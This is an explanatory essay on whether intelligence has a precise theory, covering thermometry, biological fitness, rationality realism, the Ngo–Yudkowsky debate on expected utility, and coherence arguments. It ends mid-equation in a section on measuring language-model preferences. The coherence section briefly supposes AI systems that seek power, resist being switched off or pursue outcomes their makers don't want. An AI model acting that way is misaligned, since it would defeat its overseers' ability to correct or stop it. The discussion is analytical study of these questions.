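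In the nineteenth century, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault got round this by checking only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he varied something that shouldn't matter. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 °C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other. This gave people a reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove them right. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined an absolute scale from the theory of heat engines, and his work with James Joule helped connect it to real gas thermometers. Chang calls this way of working epistemic iteration. You start from a standard you know is imperfect, use it to learn more, and use what you learn to correct the standard.

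The study of intelligence could go the same way, with rough tests leading to a theory that corrects the tests. But thermometer makers had an advantage, because mercury and alcohol thermometers ranked things from cold to hot in the same order, even though they gave different measurements of how much hotter one thing was than another. Tests of AI models often rank the models in different orders. They also do badly on Regnault's check, since changing the mix of tests in the Artificial Analysis index erased one model's lead over another.

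### What biologists can calculate about fitness

An organism's fitness is roughly the number of descendants it can expect to leave. This depends on its whole body, its genes, the weather, its predators and its rivals, so Ngo argued that biologists have excellent reasons not to expect a simple formula for it. They can still calculate a good deal. Animal breeders, for example, use the breeder's equation:

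$$R = h^2 S$$

The selection differential $S$ is the difference between a trait's average among the animals chosen as parents and its average in the whole population. The heritability $h^2$ is roughly the share of the variation in the trait that parents reliably pass on through their genes. The response $R$ is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. Suppose a farmer's sheep weigh 80 kg on average, and the farmer breeds only from rams and ewes that average 85 kg, so $S = 5$. If $h^2 = 0.4$, then $R = 0.4 \times 5 = 2$, and the next generation should average 82 kg under the same conditions.

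The farmer doesn't need to know which genes matter or how they affect growth. But somebody has to measure the heritability, and the figure holds only for that flock in those conditions. It also changes as selection uses up the variation, so the farmer can't assume that the sheep will be 100 kg heavier after fifty generations.

The comparison with fitness is therefore less pessimistic than it sounds. If intelligence is like fitness, researchers might still find exact laws for how an ability changes under a given kind of training. But they would have to measure the inputs to those laws separately for each kind of system, and they would have no formula for calculating a system's level of intelligence from its design.

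### Theories without equations

Some of the most important scientific theories began without numbers. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, called these "laws of qualitative structure" in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). Their examples included the cell doctrine (all living things consist of cells) and germ theory (tiny organisms cause most diseases). Many diseases turned out to have other causes, but germ theory transformed medicine because doctors who accepted it knew what to look for.

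Newell and Simon contrasted the cell and germ theories with the theory that matter is made of atoms. Chemists soon made atomic theory quantitative because there are only a few kinds of atoms and they are simple. Cells and germs are far more varied, so the basic ideas about them have stayed qualitative and biologists have filled in the details case by case.

Newell and Simon believed that AI had a law of this kind too. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols, combines them into larger expressions, and has procedures for creating, changing, copying and deleting those expressions. A computer running an ordinary program is the standard example. They proposed that physical symbol systems have the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that anything with general intelligence would be a symbol system, and that people could organise any large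 enough symbol system to be intelligent.

Language models run on ordinary computers, which fits the claim of sufficiency. But any program can run on a computer, and Newell and Simon made the stronger claim that intelligence works by manipulating symbols. Whether that's true of a trained network depends on how loosely you interpret "symbol", because the network consists of numbers that nobody wrote. The hypothesis has the same form as the germ theory, but it has been a much less fruitful guide to building intelligent systems. Programmers who accepted it wrote explicit rules for handling symbols, whereas today's most capable systems came from training networks on data.

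### Why vitalism led nowhere

Newell and Simon also denied that there was any "intelligence principle", just as there is no "vital principle" that makes things alive. They were alluding to vitalism, the belief that physics and chemistry can never fully account for life. As late as 1903, the eminent physicist Lord Kelvin claimed that biologists were once again accepting "something beyond mere gravitational, chemical, and physical forces". Yudkowsky and Soares quote him in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

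The embryologist Hans Driesch is a good example of what went wrong. In the 1890s he shook apart the two cells of a newly divided sea urchin egg, and each grew into a complete, small larva instead of half of one. The experiment was excellent, but he came to explain the result by a non-physical agency that guides an embryo towards its proper form. He could have credited the same agency if the cells had grown into two half-larvae. Nobody could detect a vital force independently of the facts it was meant to explain, or test whether one animal had more of it than another.

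The more fruitful concepts let people make claims that an independent check could show to be wrong. You can put a thermometer in two liquids and predict which will warm the other when you mix them. A doctor who blames a germ for a disease can look for the germ and fail to find it. "Intelligence" meets this standard to some extent for people, since you can rate a general on chess and war games before a battle. It does so less well for machines, because nobody has shown that the same few tests predict performance elsewhere for every kind of mind.

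### Realism about rationality

According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, people in AI safety had long discussed this question under various names, and still don't agree on exactly what the disagreement is. Ngo called the view that intelligence is like momentum "realism about rationality", by analogy with moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts.

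Ngo thought that someone with this mindset would find it natural to believe that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general, that there is an ideal way to make decisions, and that a machine with general intelligence will very likely be an agent. They would also find it natural to believe that any body of evidence justifies one correct degree of confidence, even for a thinker with limited computing power. In ethics, they would be drawn to the beliefs that moral reasoning is quite like mathematics and that contradictory preferences are really bad even when they cause no obvious harm. Ngo wanted people to notice that they were relying on a shared assumption, but he didn't claim that these beliefs were all false.

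A conversation about ethics had prompted this. Ngo said that evolution gave us a jumble of moral intuitions, so it was fine to accept some contradictions among them. A friend replied that this was like adopting the intuition that 51 is prime as an axiom, even though 51 is 3 times 17. The friend added that if someone scaled Ngo up to a vastly larger brain, the contradiction would break his thinking. Ngo answered that a much smarter mind might still be an untidy collection of parts, and that there might be no single correct way to scale a person up.

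We successfully predict people's behavior every day by treating them as having consistent beliefs and goals, even though nobody is fully consistent. Ngo asked what happens when we apply this model to a far more intelligent agent. Doing so might be like using Newton's physics where Einstein's is more accurate, which works well except in extreme cases. Or it might be like a caveman using his intuitions about thrown rocks to reason about outer space.

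By 2020 Ngo had decided that the dispute was mainly about how much we can learn about the machines people worry about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. He now separated this from the question of whether intelligence follows laws at all. Physicists worked out how voltage, current and resistance are related before they knew about electrons, and researchers might find similar laws for intelligence without any notion of a perfect mind. You can say that one person is more intelligent than another without believing that perfect intelligence exists, just as you can say that one animal is fitter than another even though perfect fitness, which would mean having infinitely many offspring, isn't a useful idealisation.

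Temperature shows that a limit can be meaningful even if nothing ever reaches it. Absolute zero is −273.15 °C whatever thermometer you use. Hutter's AIXI, the best-known candidate for perfect intelligence, is a weaker example of such a limit because its score depends heavily on the choice of reference machine. Daniel Filan, who believed in some form of rationality realism and expected a theory about as neat as electromagnetism, admitted that this dependence troubled him. On current evidence, Ngo was right to doubt this limit, although a better definition of perfect intelligence might avoid the problem.

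### How exact a theory would have to be

Abram Demski, one of the researchers Ngo had in mind, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation co-founded by Yudkowsky that studied the mathematics of rational agents. He replied that rationality probably is more like fitness than momentum, but that this hardly mattered. He argued that biologists who noticed the similarities among animals had good reason to want a theory of evolution, however messy fitness might be.

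Demski added that biologists have built further theories on the concept of fitness, such as kin selection. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread if

$$rB > C$$

where $C$ is the cost to the helper in offspring, $B$ is the benefit to the relative, and $r$ measures how closely related they are. Full siblings have an $r$ of 1/2, so giving up one offspring is worthwhile, from the gene's point of view, if it lets a sibling have more than two extra. Demski expected a theory of agents to allow predictions in broad strokes, not an exact forecast of what a learning system will learn. He thought that a better contrast with momentum would have been something from social psychology, such as the bystander effect, the tendency of people to help less when others are present.

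Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, defended a view closer to realism. Kosoy wouldn't expect a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, but would expect a fairly simple account of what shapes continents can have. A human brain is like one coastline, full of accidents, while a theory of intelligence would cover all possible minds. Kosoy compared such a theory to complexity theory, which Adams had used as a model of an exact theory. Complexity theory can't tell a programmer what the best program is, but it can show that no program will solve every large case of a problem quickly.

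Another commenter objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with 1,024 rows and columns, takes about 1.07 billion multiplications by the textbook method. A more complicated method needs about 282 million, and the methods that are even faster for enormous tables are far more complicated still. Perhaps better minds are also more complicated. Kosoy answered that either the improvements stop at some best method that people can understand, or they go on forever and mathematicians could hope to prove that, so there would be a theory either way. This seems right, but a proof that better minds are always more complicated wouldn't help much in predicting what a particular mind will do.

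Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised what seems to be the most serious practical difficulty. People build complicated things in layers. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python doesn't have to think about the circuits that do the addition, because the circuits practically never get it wrong. With an imprecise theory, you can take one step safely but not many. Doctors can use natural selection to conclude that antibiotics shouldn't be overused, but they couldn't stack ten more theories on top. If ten layers fail independently and each is reliable 99.99 percent of the time, the whole stack is reliable 99.9 percent of the time. If each is reliable 80 percent of the time, the stack is reliable only about 11 percent of the time.

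Shah guessed, without much confidence, that theories of rationality would always be imprecise and that real AI systems were at least two layers above them. According to Issa Rice's wiki, this objection differs from Ngo's. Ngo doubted that there was an exact theory to find, while Shah mainly doubted that MIRI's theories would help make AI safe.

Filan replied that people build on inexact theories. Business schools teach rough theories of management that seem to make companies more productive, and a computer keeps working when a few transistors fail because engineers allowed for that. Demski answered that computer security experts need only an argument that relies on a few very likely assumptions, not an exact model of every attacker. Shah responded that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. That response has become stronger since, because developers made today's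 leading models without using a theory of rationality. Even a perfect theory of that kind would describe these models only if training happened to produce something that fits it.

### Evidence that intelligence is intelligible

Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) looked for evidence on this question in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, eight years before Ngo's essay. They called intelligence intelligible to the extent that efficient methods for it follow from simple general principles, as in physics. The computer scientist John McCarthy leaned toward this view when he joked that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the conceptual breakthroughs coming before the big engineering project. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby leaned toward the opposite view, comparing the mind to a Swiss army knife, a collection of tools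 that each evolved for a particular problem.

Some of the evidence favoured McCarthy. Brain size is correlated with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, which suggests that evolution can improve a brain by adding more of the same material. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it can't be very hard to evolve once an animal has a nervous system. On the other hand, people are excellent at seeing and navigating but bad at long mental arithmetic, as you would expect if their minds were mostly sets of tools for problems their ancestors faced. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence weakly favoured intelligibility.

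Salamon and colleagues wrote that if intelligence was intelligible, human-level AI would probably come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning. If it wasn't, progress would be gradual and based on black boxes too complicated for proofs of safety. Developers have made most of their progress with black boxes and more hardware, so by this reasoning we should now think intelligence is less intelligible than Salamon and colleagues did in 2010. But the training procedure is simple and general, and only the model it produces is hard to understand. Their analysis treated the design of an AI as a single thing that would be either simple or complicated.

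Yudkowsky and Soares relied on the same distinction when they argued in 2025 that intelligence is understandable in principle. They accept that ChatGPT might still baffle scientists after decades of study, but say this wouldn't make intelligence incomprehensible, just as fire is comprehensible even though the path of each ember is unpredictable. They give four reasons for their view.

People who declared something beyond science, such as the vitalists, have a poor record. That is good evidence against minds being off limits. It's weaker evidence that the eventual theory of intelligence will be compact, because scientists came to understand life mostly through an enormous number of particular mechanisms, not one equation.

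They also point to how much we have yet to learn about the level between neurons and everyday psychology. Your mother can predict your behaviour better than any formal model of the brain, so your behaviour must have patterns that nobody has written down. But her knowledge may be mostly about you, in which case writing it down would produce a theory of one person. Some people with amnesia repeatedly tell the same joke in the same words, which suggests that a stable calculation produces it.

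They are confident mainly because researchers have already made progress. Computer scientists can define what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, and statisticians can calculate how strongly a piece of evidence favours one over the other. Programmers wrote Deep Blue by hand and can explain every part of it. In *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, on the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares add that researchers have worked out how a small network does addition, and why models sometimes rank 9.11 above 9.9 (they treat the numbers as dates). These are real achievements, but Deep Blue could only play chess, and Yudkowsky and Soares oversell the work on simplicity when they call such questions solved. The exact definition of simplicity is the one that Legg and Hutter used, and it has the same drawbacks.

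### One brain, many tasks

Their remaining reason is the most interesting because it is a specific claim about how minds work. Bees build hives but can't build dams. Humans might likewise have needed a separate brain area for each task, including building nuclear reactors. Instead, more or less the same genes produced brains that let people chip handaxes, make bows, invent farming and build reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that some underlying pattern makes all these tasks possible.

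The earliest handaxes are over a million and a half years old, much older than our species, so their makers' brains weren't quite the same as ours. But the argument still holds, because a living person can learn both to chip flint and to design reactors. This rules out a separate inborn ability for each task, since our ancestors were never selected for skill at nuclear engineering.

Human intelligence could still be like a Swiss army knife, because a few dozen specialised abilities could cover a huge number of tasks if people can combine them and use them for new purposes. Salamon and colleagues cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's suggestion that people handle abstract ideas by reusing the brain's visual abilities, through analogies and written symbols. Reading is a good example. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for the brain to have evolved a specialised part for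 it. Yet people who learn to read develop a patch of brain that responds to written words, in roughly the same place whatever the language, within a region that otherwise helps recognise objects and faces. So one brain can do many tasks partly because its older specialised parts can be used for new ones.

Human achievements also depend heavily on culture. It took many physicists to invent the reactor, and they had learned mathematics, chemistry and engineering that people had accumulated over thousands of years. A human raised without that knowledge would be unlikely to invent anything more advanced than a handaxe. Comparing a bee with a civilisation therefore exaggerates the difference between a bee and a person.

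There is also a mathematical reason to look outside the brain. Under the "no free lunch" theorems, no learning method beats any other on average across all possible worlds, so a method that works on many tasks must exploit something those tasks have in common. Flint, crops and uranium all obey stable laws, and a learner that assumes stable laws will do well with all three. The common pattern Yudkowsky and Soares infer could lie partly in the world.

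Even a shared mechanism needn't lead to a theory that predicts much. Engineers understand the processor that runs every program on your laptop, but they can't deduce from its design what the programs will do. Language models are similar, since the same training procedure gives them skills in law, chemistry and poetry. The argument from a shared mechanism is sound against the idea of hundreds of separate inborn skills, but it gives much less support to a compact theory for calculating what a new mind will be able to do.

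### From realism to pluralism

Ngo later adopted much of the rationality realism he had criticised. A commenter had once compared rationality realists to the astronomers who thought that planets moved in perfect circles. The commenter said that those astronomers were wrong, but that the people who found the true orbits came from their tradition, not from that of the sceptics who said nature was too messy for rules. Ngo replied that this was true of planets, but that people who study happiness or successful start-ups do better with experiments than with elegant equations. In 2021, he was still pressing Yudkowsky for advance predictions from theories of rational agents. But in 2025 he wrote that his position had changed dramatically and was now very close to rationality realism, and that we should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He has since said that the principles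 of agency are "scale-free", meaning that the same ones apply to minds, companies and nations.

Ngo's change of mind is not evidence, and the theory is still missing. Ngo's 2025 comment appeared under Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), an essay on why mathematical research into agents looks like neither ordinary mathematics nor ordinary science. Altair wrote that it was hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to the work. One critic replied that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that researchers can find out whether theirs does only by testing it on existing people and AI models. Altair answered that the aim was a theory with testable predictions about current systems, but that after more than three years there wasn't one to test. Another researcher, Cole Wyeth, reported a modest success with a loose prediction made in advance. Wyeth had predicted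 from the theory of ideal prediction that language models would be reasonably good, without special training, at continuing sequences produced by random computer programs, and apparently they are.

Other philosophers, by contrast, have questioned whether intelligence is one thing. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum from realism to pluralism. Realists think intelligence is a single universal capacity, so in principle we can rank an octopus, a person and a chatbot by how much of it they have. Pluralists think there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a particular body and environment, and that ranking them is meaningless.

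These assumptions affect how people interpret the same results. When larger models improve smoothly at many tasks, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see developers getting better at tests that people designed. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Oldenburg and colleagues class as a pluralist, has criticised people for calling each new success a first step towards general intelligence. She quotes an engineer's joke that this is like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon. One of the claims she criticised was made by Scott Alexander in 2019 about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The comparison now looks weak in that case, because developers went on to get much more general abilities from larger models of the same family.

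Oldenburg and colleagues' example of desert ants shows why the dispute is hard to settle. An ant keeps track of how far it has walked and in which directions, then heads straight home. If it goes 30 metres north and 40 metres east, its nest is 50 metres away to the southwest. Realists say that the ant and a human navigator are solving the same problem in different ways. Pluralists say that "the problem" exists only for the scientist watching. We can use the mathematics of navigation to predict the ant's behaviour without deciding whether ants and human navigators share a single kind of intelligence. If you pick up the ant and put it down somewhere else, it should walk the same 50 metres in the same direction and miss the nest, as real desert ants do.

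Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If any way of thinking that suits its environment counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists would do better to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents. They also associate realists with fears of superintelligence, and pluralists with more immediate harms such as misinformation and biased algorithms. This link is loose, because a machine that was good at hacking and persuasion could be extremely dangerous even if there were no such thing as general intelligence.

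The comparison with fitness suggests that the two views aren't complete opposites. The traits that make an oak fit have almost nothing in common with those that make a shark fit, and ranking them by fitness would make no sense. Yet the theory of natural selection covers both, and the breeder's equation applies to oaks as well as sheep. Intelligence could likewise be plural, with very different abilities in different systems but general laws about how those abilities develop.

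If so, we should be wary of assuming that abilities that go together in people will go together in machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, in patterns we don't see in people. A machine that fails at something a child can do might still outdo every expert at something else, and one brilliant result doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities we would expect of a person who produced it.

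## Does expected utility theory predict anything about minds?

Yudkowsky's case for alarm about AI relies heavily on expected utility theory. He expects any machine that can solve hard new problems to weigh outcomes by value and probability, roughly as the theory describes, and so to be effective at bringing about outcomes its makers may not want. In September 2021, Ngo asked him what the theory had ever successfully predicted. Their written conversation is probably the most direct argument about whether to trust a framework for intelligence that has no record of successful predictions.

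### Ngo asks for a successful prediction

Ngo started with economics, where people use expected utility most, and asked whether the theory's successes there were important evidence. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains for running around the savanna, and the same brains took people to the Moon, which suggests that something simple and general was at work. Ngo replied that he was asking for predictions someone had made with the theory that had come true, not for evidence in general.

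Yudkowsky said that expected utility theory rarely makes new predictions about minds, because people had already made the same predictions for shallower reasons. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. An imaginary sceptic, Simplicio, objects that this is common sense and not an advance prediction, because everybody already knew people enjoy orgasms. Yudkowsky thought Simplicio was overlooking how the world could have been different. If evolution hadn't shaped our minds, he argued, there would be no reason to expect animals to want things connected with reproduction rather than things connected with rolling down hills.

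Ngo agreed that most of a theory's predictions won't be new. But biologists have also used evolution to make many novel predictions, and he thought people should be able to do the same with expected utility theory if it was equally powerful. Yudkowsky then predicted that if developers train a large network until it solves lots of novel problems, the network will tend to put weights on aspects of outcomes and on possible futures, and roughly multiply the two to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. Ngo pointed out that this hadn't been confirmed yet. Yudkowsky's examples of confirmed predictions were that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way round a regulation that stops them making it.

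Ngo said any theory could fit facts like those. Yudkowsky answered that this is true only if someone derives the predictions incorrectly, and Ngo replied that they were arguing about whether Yudkowsky had derived his correctly. This seems to be their main disagreement. Old facts can support a theory, as most philosophers now accept, but only if they follow from it and don't follow equally well from its rivals. The orgasm example supports evolutionary psychology because no rival explains why reproduction in particular should be enjoyable. But the main rival to expected utility theory, the everyday view that people act on their desires and beliefs, also predicts that people want some things more than others and look for ways round regulations.

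Expected utility theory adds arithmetic to the everyday view, and economists have tested the arithmetic. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices. In one, you can have a million dollars for certain, or a gamble with an 89 percent chance of a million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. In the other, you can have an 11 percent chance of a million or a 10 percent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first case and the chance of five million in the second. If nothing has a utility of zero, these choices imply

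$$0.11\,U(\$1\text{m}) > 0.10\,U(\$5\text{m}) \quad \text{and} \quad 0.10\,U(\$5\text{m}) > 0.11\,U(\$1\text{m})$$

which can't both be true. Yudkowsky claimed only that capable minds follow the theory roughly, so Allais's example doesn't refute him. It does show that the theory makes risky predictions when you specify the outcomes, and that humans fail some of them.

Ngo worried that when a theory fits the known facts beautifully, people often greatly overestimate how much those facts support it. He thought testing advance predictions was almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky replied that we know of only two major cases of general optimisation, natural selection and humans. He said we can either reason carefully about these, even though we already know how they turned out, or claim to be too humble to do so while relying on unstated theories. Ngo thought having only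 two cases made it worse that nobody had used expected utility theory to predict anything new about them.

They also disagreed about what would count as a prediction. Yudkowsky asked for a novel prediction from the notion of probability, and Ngo suggested most applications of the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that by this standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility, including those for deciding when to stop searching and accept an offer. He thought such a claim would be too easy to make and wouldn't settle whether future machines will contain anything like those algorithms.

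Yudkowsky admitted that the missing evidence should affect his confidence. If this were thermodynamics, he said, there would be no debate, and he would just tell people they couldn't build a perpetual motion machine. He compared his real situation to being lost in a forest and trying to work out which way is north. He said it would be a mistake to walk as confidently as if you had a detailed map, or to stand around lamenting that you have no experimentally tested theory of forests.

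This is a reasonable description of how to act under uncertainty, but it fits awkwardly with something Yudkowsky had said earlier that day. Ngo had asked him how likely it was that a "miracle", meaning a favourable development that Yudkowsky's model didn't lead him to expect, would save humanity. Yudkowsky said less than 10 percent. He added that much of this pessimism came from how unprepared people were to take advantage of a miracle, so the number doesn't measure only his trust in the theory. Still, being over 90 percent confident that no miracle will save humanity is a lot of confidence for someone without a map, unless nearly every direction leads to disaster, and the theory was supposed to help establish, among other things, whether that is true.

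### Tools that can't be refuted

Yudkowsky later suggested that Ngo was judging expected utility by the wrong standard. In a comment reproduced in the discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky, he distinguished empirical theories from what he called validities, logical tools such as arithmetic and probability. Astronomers used Newton's theory of gravity, an empirical theory, to predict the existence of Neptune. Arithmetic has produced no comparable prediction, but nobody distrusts it for that reason.

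No discovery about AI could refute von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because it only describes what follows if an agent meets certain conditions. Experiments can't refute arithmetic either. A litre of water and a litre of pure alcohol make only about 1.9 litres when mixed, but one plus one is still two. The mistake is to add the volumes of different liquids, which don't simply add up as masses do.

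Yudkowsky thought that Ngo should ask how we know that a real system comes close to the abstraction, instead of asking for proof that the abstraction is powerful. He imagined someone asking Newton to show that calculus had produced a valuable object, as alchemists were supposed to, when the person should have asked why these particular equations described the planets.

The distinction is sound, but it makes expected utility theory less useful as evidence. If the theory is a validity, we can't infer anything about future machines from it until somebody shows that they meet its conditions. The claim that they do is empirical and needs the sort of support Ngo was asking for.

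Ngo replied that he had an even more basic question, whether the abstraction made sense at all outside a few special cases. When Yudkowsky told him that some fact was a prediction of the theory, Ngo felt much as he would if the investor George Soros called it a prediction of "reflexivity", Soros's idea that investors' beliefs about markets change those markets. He couldn't tell whether the concept was precise enough to predict anything. Ngo thought it would be best for Yudkowsky to explain the whole concept. Since that was hard, his fallback was to ask for impressive advance predictions, which help to tell "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors". He compared asking for such predictions to asking people to bet on their beliefs.

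He gave fluid dynamics as an exaggerated example of such a metaphor. Money flows and economies can be turbulent, but nobody can apply the equations for water in a pipe to an economy. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's idea contained something more important than this, but that nobody had identified it precisely. He also distinguished what Yudkowsky should believe from what everyone else should. Someone who has worked with an idea for years may have good reasons to trust it that are hard to put into words. Other people can't inspect those reasons, so asking for a prediction is one of the few ways they can check them.

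### Wentworth's bacteria

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who sided more with Yudkowsky, responded to this request with a prediction about bacteria. He said it should count as an advance prediction because he hadn't seen any results testing it.

A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, membrane fats and many other substances. It can often convert one substance into another and back, because its surroundings sometimes contain plenty of the first and sometimes plenty of the second. But running both reactions at once would waste energy. Wentworth generalised this to any number of reactions. He predicted that at any given time, we should be able to assign a value to every substance in the cell such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

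Suppose the cell can turn A into B by spending one unit of ATP, the molecule that carries energy around cells, and can turn B back into A without getting the ATP back. If both reactions run, then neither of them can lose value, so

$$v(A) + v(\text{ATP}) \le v(B) \quad \text{and} \quad v(B) \le v(A)$$

Together these imply that ATP is worth nothing or less than nothing, which is absurd for the substance that powers the cell. So if biologists found a bacterium running both reactions at full speed, no sensible set of values would fit its behavior. In a cell with hundreds of reactions, the wasteful loops could be long and hard to spot, and the prediction is that the cell will avoid those too.

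This only involves utility. To bring in probability, Wentworth considered resources that an organism stores for later, such as fat. If fat is worth 10 in a famine and 1 in times of plenty, and the organism acts as if a famine has a 30 percent chance, then stored fat should be worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. The organism should also act as if the chance of famine is 30 percent when it stores anything else. Wentworth called this version less fleshed out, but it's closer to the dispute, because it predicts that an organism's different decisions imply the same probabilities.

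Biochemists have long known about the simplest case, in which cells tend to control such pairs of reactions together, so that the signals that speed one up slow the other down. The real test of the theory would be to check long loops that nobody has examined. Ngo called the proposal a very useful example and thought collecting more like it was one of the most promising ways to resolve the disagreement.

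Wentworth added that if the prediction failed, biologists would probably have discovered something interesting, such as a use for the resource that they hadn't understood. A commenter objected that this seemed to protect the theory from any result. Wentworth answered that this claim was also a prediction, and that if biologists investigated the apparent waste and found no use for it, that would be very strong evidence against the theory.

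Another commenter defended this way of reasoning with an example from thermodynamics, which limits the efficiency of any heat engine. If somebody showed you an engine that beat the limit, you would look for a hidden source of energy before giving up thermodynamics, though you should eventually give it up if you saw enough such engines.

Astronomers did this with Newton's theory of gravity, with mixed results. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, many assumed another unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a different theory of gravity. Both assumptions were legitimate because astronomers could test them by pointing a telescope at the right part of the sky and seeing whether a planet was there.

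"A use we haven't understood" is harder to look for than a planet, because many different things could be a use. Some biologists think bumblebees run a wasteful pair of reactions to warm their flight muscles, so even heat can count. Being ready to respond quickly can count too, and Wentworth himself expected exceptions in signalling networks, where cells burn energy for this reason. To make the prediction testable, researchers would have to decide beforehand what would show that there is no hidden use. For example, they could disable the wasteful loop in some bacteria and grow them alongside normal ones. If the altered bacteria did better in every condition the species usually meets, it would be hard to argue that the loop was useful.

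Success with bacteria would support the claim that natural selection produces efficient users of resources. But bacteria lack the ability that worries Yudkowsky, which is to imagine the future and choose a path through it. Wentworth distinguished coherent use of resources from pursuing outcomes, and thought each could exist without much of the other. So even an excellent result would leave open what kind of minds AI developers will produce.

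### Does every behaviour maximise something?

Shah has a more basic objection, which is that some utility function fits any behaviour at all. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates it with a creature that just twitches. To construct the utility function, let $h$ be everything that has happened to an agent so far and $a$ be its next action. Then define

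$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would in fact do } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Any agent gets the highest possible score at every step under a utility function that rewards exactly what it does. A twitching creature, for example, maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. So if all we know about a machine is that it maximises some utility function, we can't infer that it will seek power, resist being switched off, or do anything else in particular.

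The trick depends on what counts as an outcome. If the outcomes are entire histories, including every action along the way, no behaviour can be inconsistent, because no two situations are ever the same. Redefining the outcomes can also remove the contradiction in Allais's example. You could say that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is a different outcome from just winning nothing, because you would regret it. But the theory then no longer makes a prediction about the example.

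Yudkowsky thinks this misses the point. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap they prefer. After three swaps, they'll have the fruit they started with and be three cents poorer. You could still call them rational by supposing that they value histories full of circular trades. But developers train AI systems by grading the results of their actions, and a system that goes round in circles scores poorly. Yudkowsky argues that training will therefore remove such preferences, and that natural selection did the same in animals.

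This is a good argument, but as another commenter replied, it makes two claims: that the agent will care about outcomes, and that an agent that cares about outcomes needs consistent preferences to do well. The mathematics supports only the second. The first is an empirical claim about how people train AI. The commenter imagined teenagers playing a stock market game who don't care about ending up with the most pretend money and only want the share prices to show their favourite numbers. They would pass up easy profits, and no theorem would imply that they were making a mistake. Someone else answered that these teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who did care about profit. That seems true of markets, but it means that the pressure to care about profit comes from competition rather than logic.

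*There are no coherence theorems* goes further than Shah. It argues that no theorem supports a claim often made in AI safety, that agents who don't maximise expected utility must be liable to follow dominated strategies, meaning strategies that some available alternative beats. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that agents who meet their conditions act as if they maximise expected utility, but not that agents who break those conditions are liable to follow dominated strategies. For example, someone might have no preference between two careers, and still have none when a small bonus is added to one of them. This person breaks the condition that an agent can rank every option, but can still avoid dominated strategies by never accepting an option that is worse than one they turned down earlier.

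Despite the objection, Shah thinks people will probably build AI systems that pursue goals, and agrees with Yudkowsky that reasoning about consequences is a major danger. But in Shah's view, the reasons for expecting such systems are facts about people and training methods, and the theorem adds almost nothing to them.

A better reply from the theory's defenders is that it is really a claim about simple utility functions. Shah's construction is as complicated as the behaviour it describes, so it doesn't help predict what the agent will do next. By contrast, "it's trying to win at chess" is a short description that covers billions of positions nobody has seen. You can predict that a strong chess program will beat you without knowing which moves it will make. On this view, expected utility theory is the claim that a simple goal plus a simple picture of the world will usually explain a highly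 capable agent better than a list of habits.

That claim is an improvement because it could be false. The usual theorems don't support it, though, as a commenter who defended it more or less conceded. Everyday psychology offers a rival description that is sometimes simpler. For example, "never lie" is a short rule, but it's awkward to write as a utility function over outcomes, because an honest person usually won't tell one lie even to prevent two lies by other people. Many people follow rules like this, so if we assume that capable minds always have simple goals about outcomes, we may be wrong about human minds, which are the ones we know best.

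### Measuring the preferences of language models

Language models allow a more direct test, since researchers can ask them thousands of questions about what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models this way on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and made it choose "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the order swapped and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

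Then they fitted a utility function. In their version, each outcome has an average utility $m$ and a variance $s^2$ that allows for inconsistent answers. To predict how a model will choose between outcomes 1 and 2, you calculate

$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}$$

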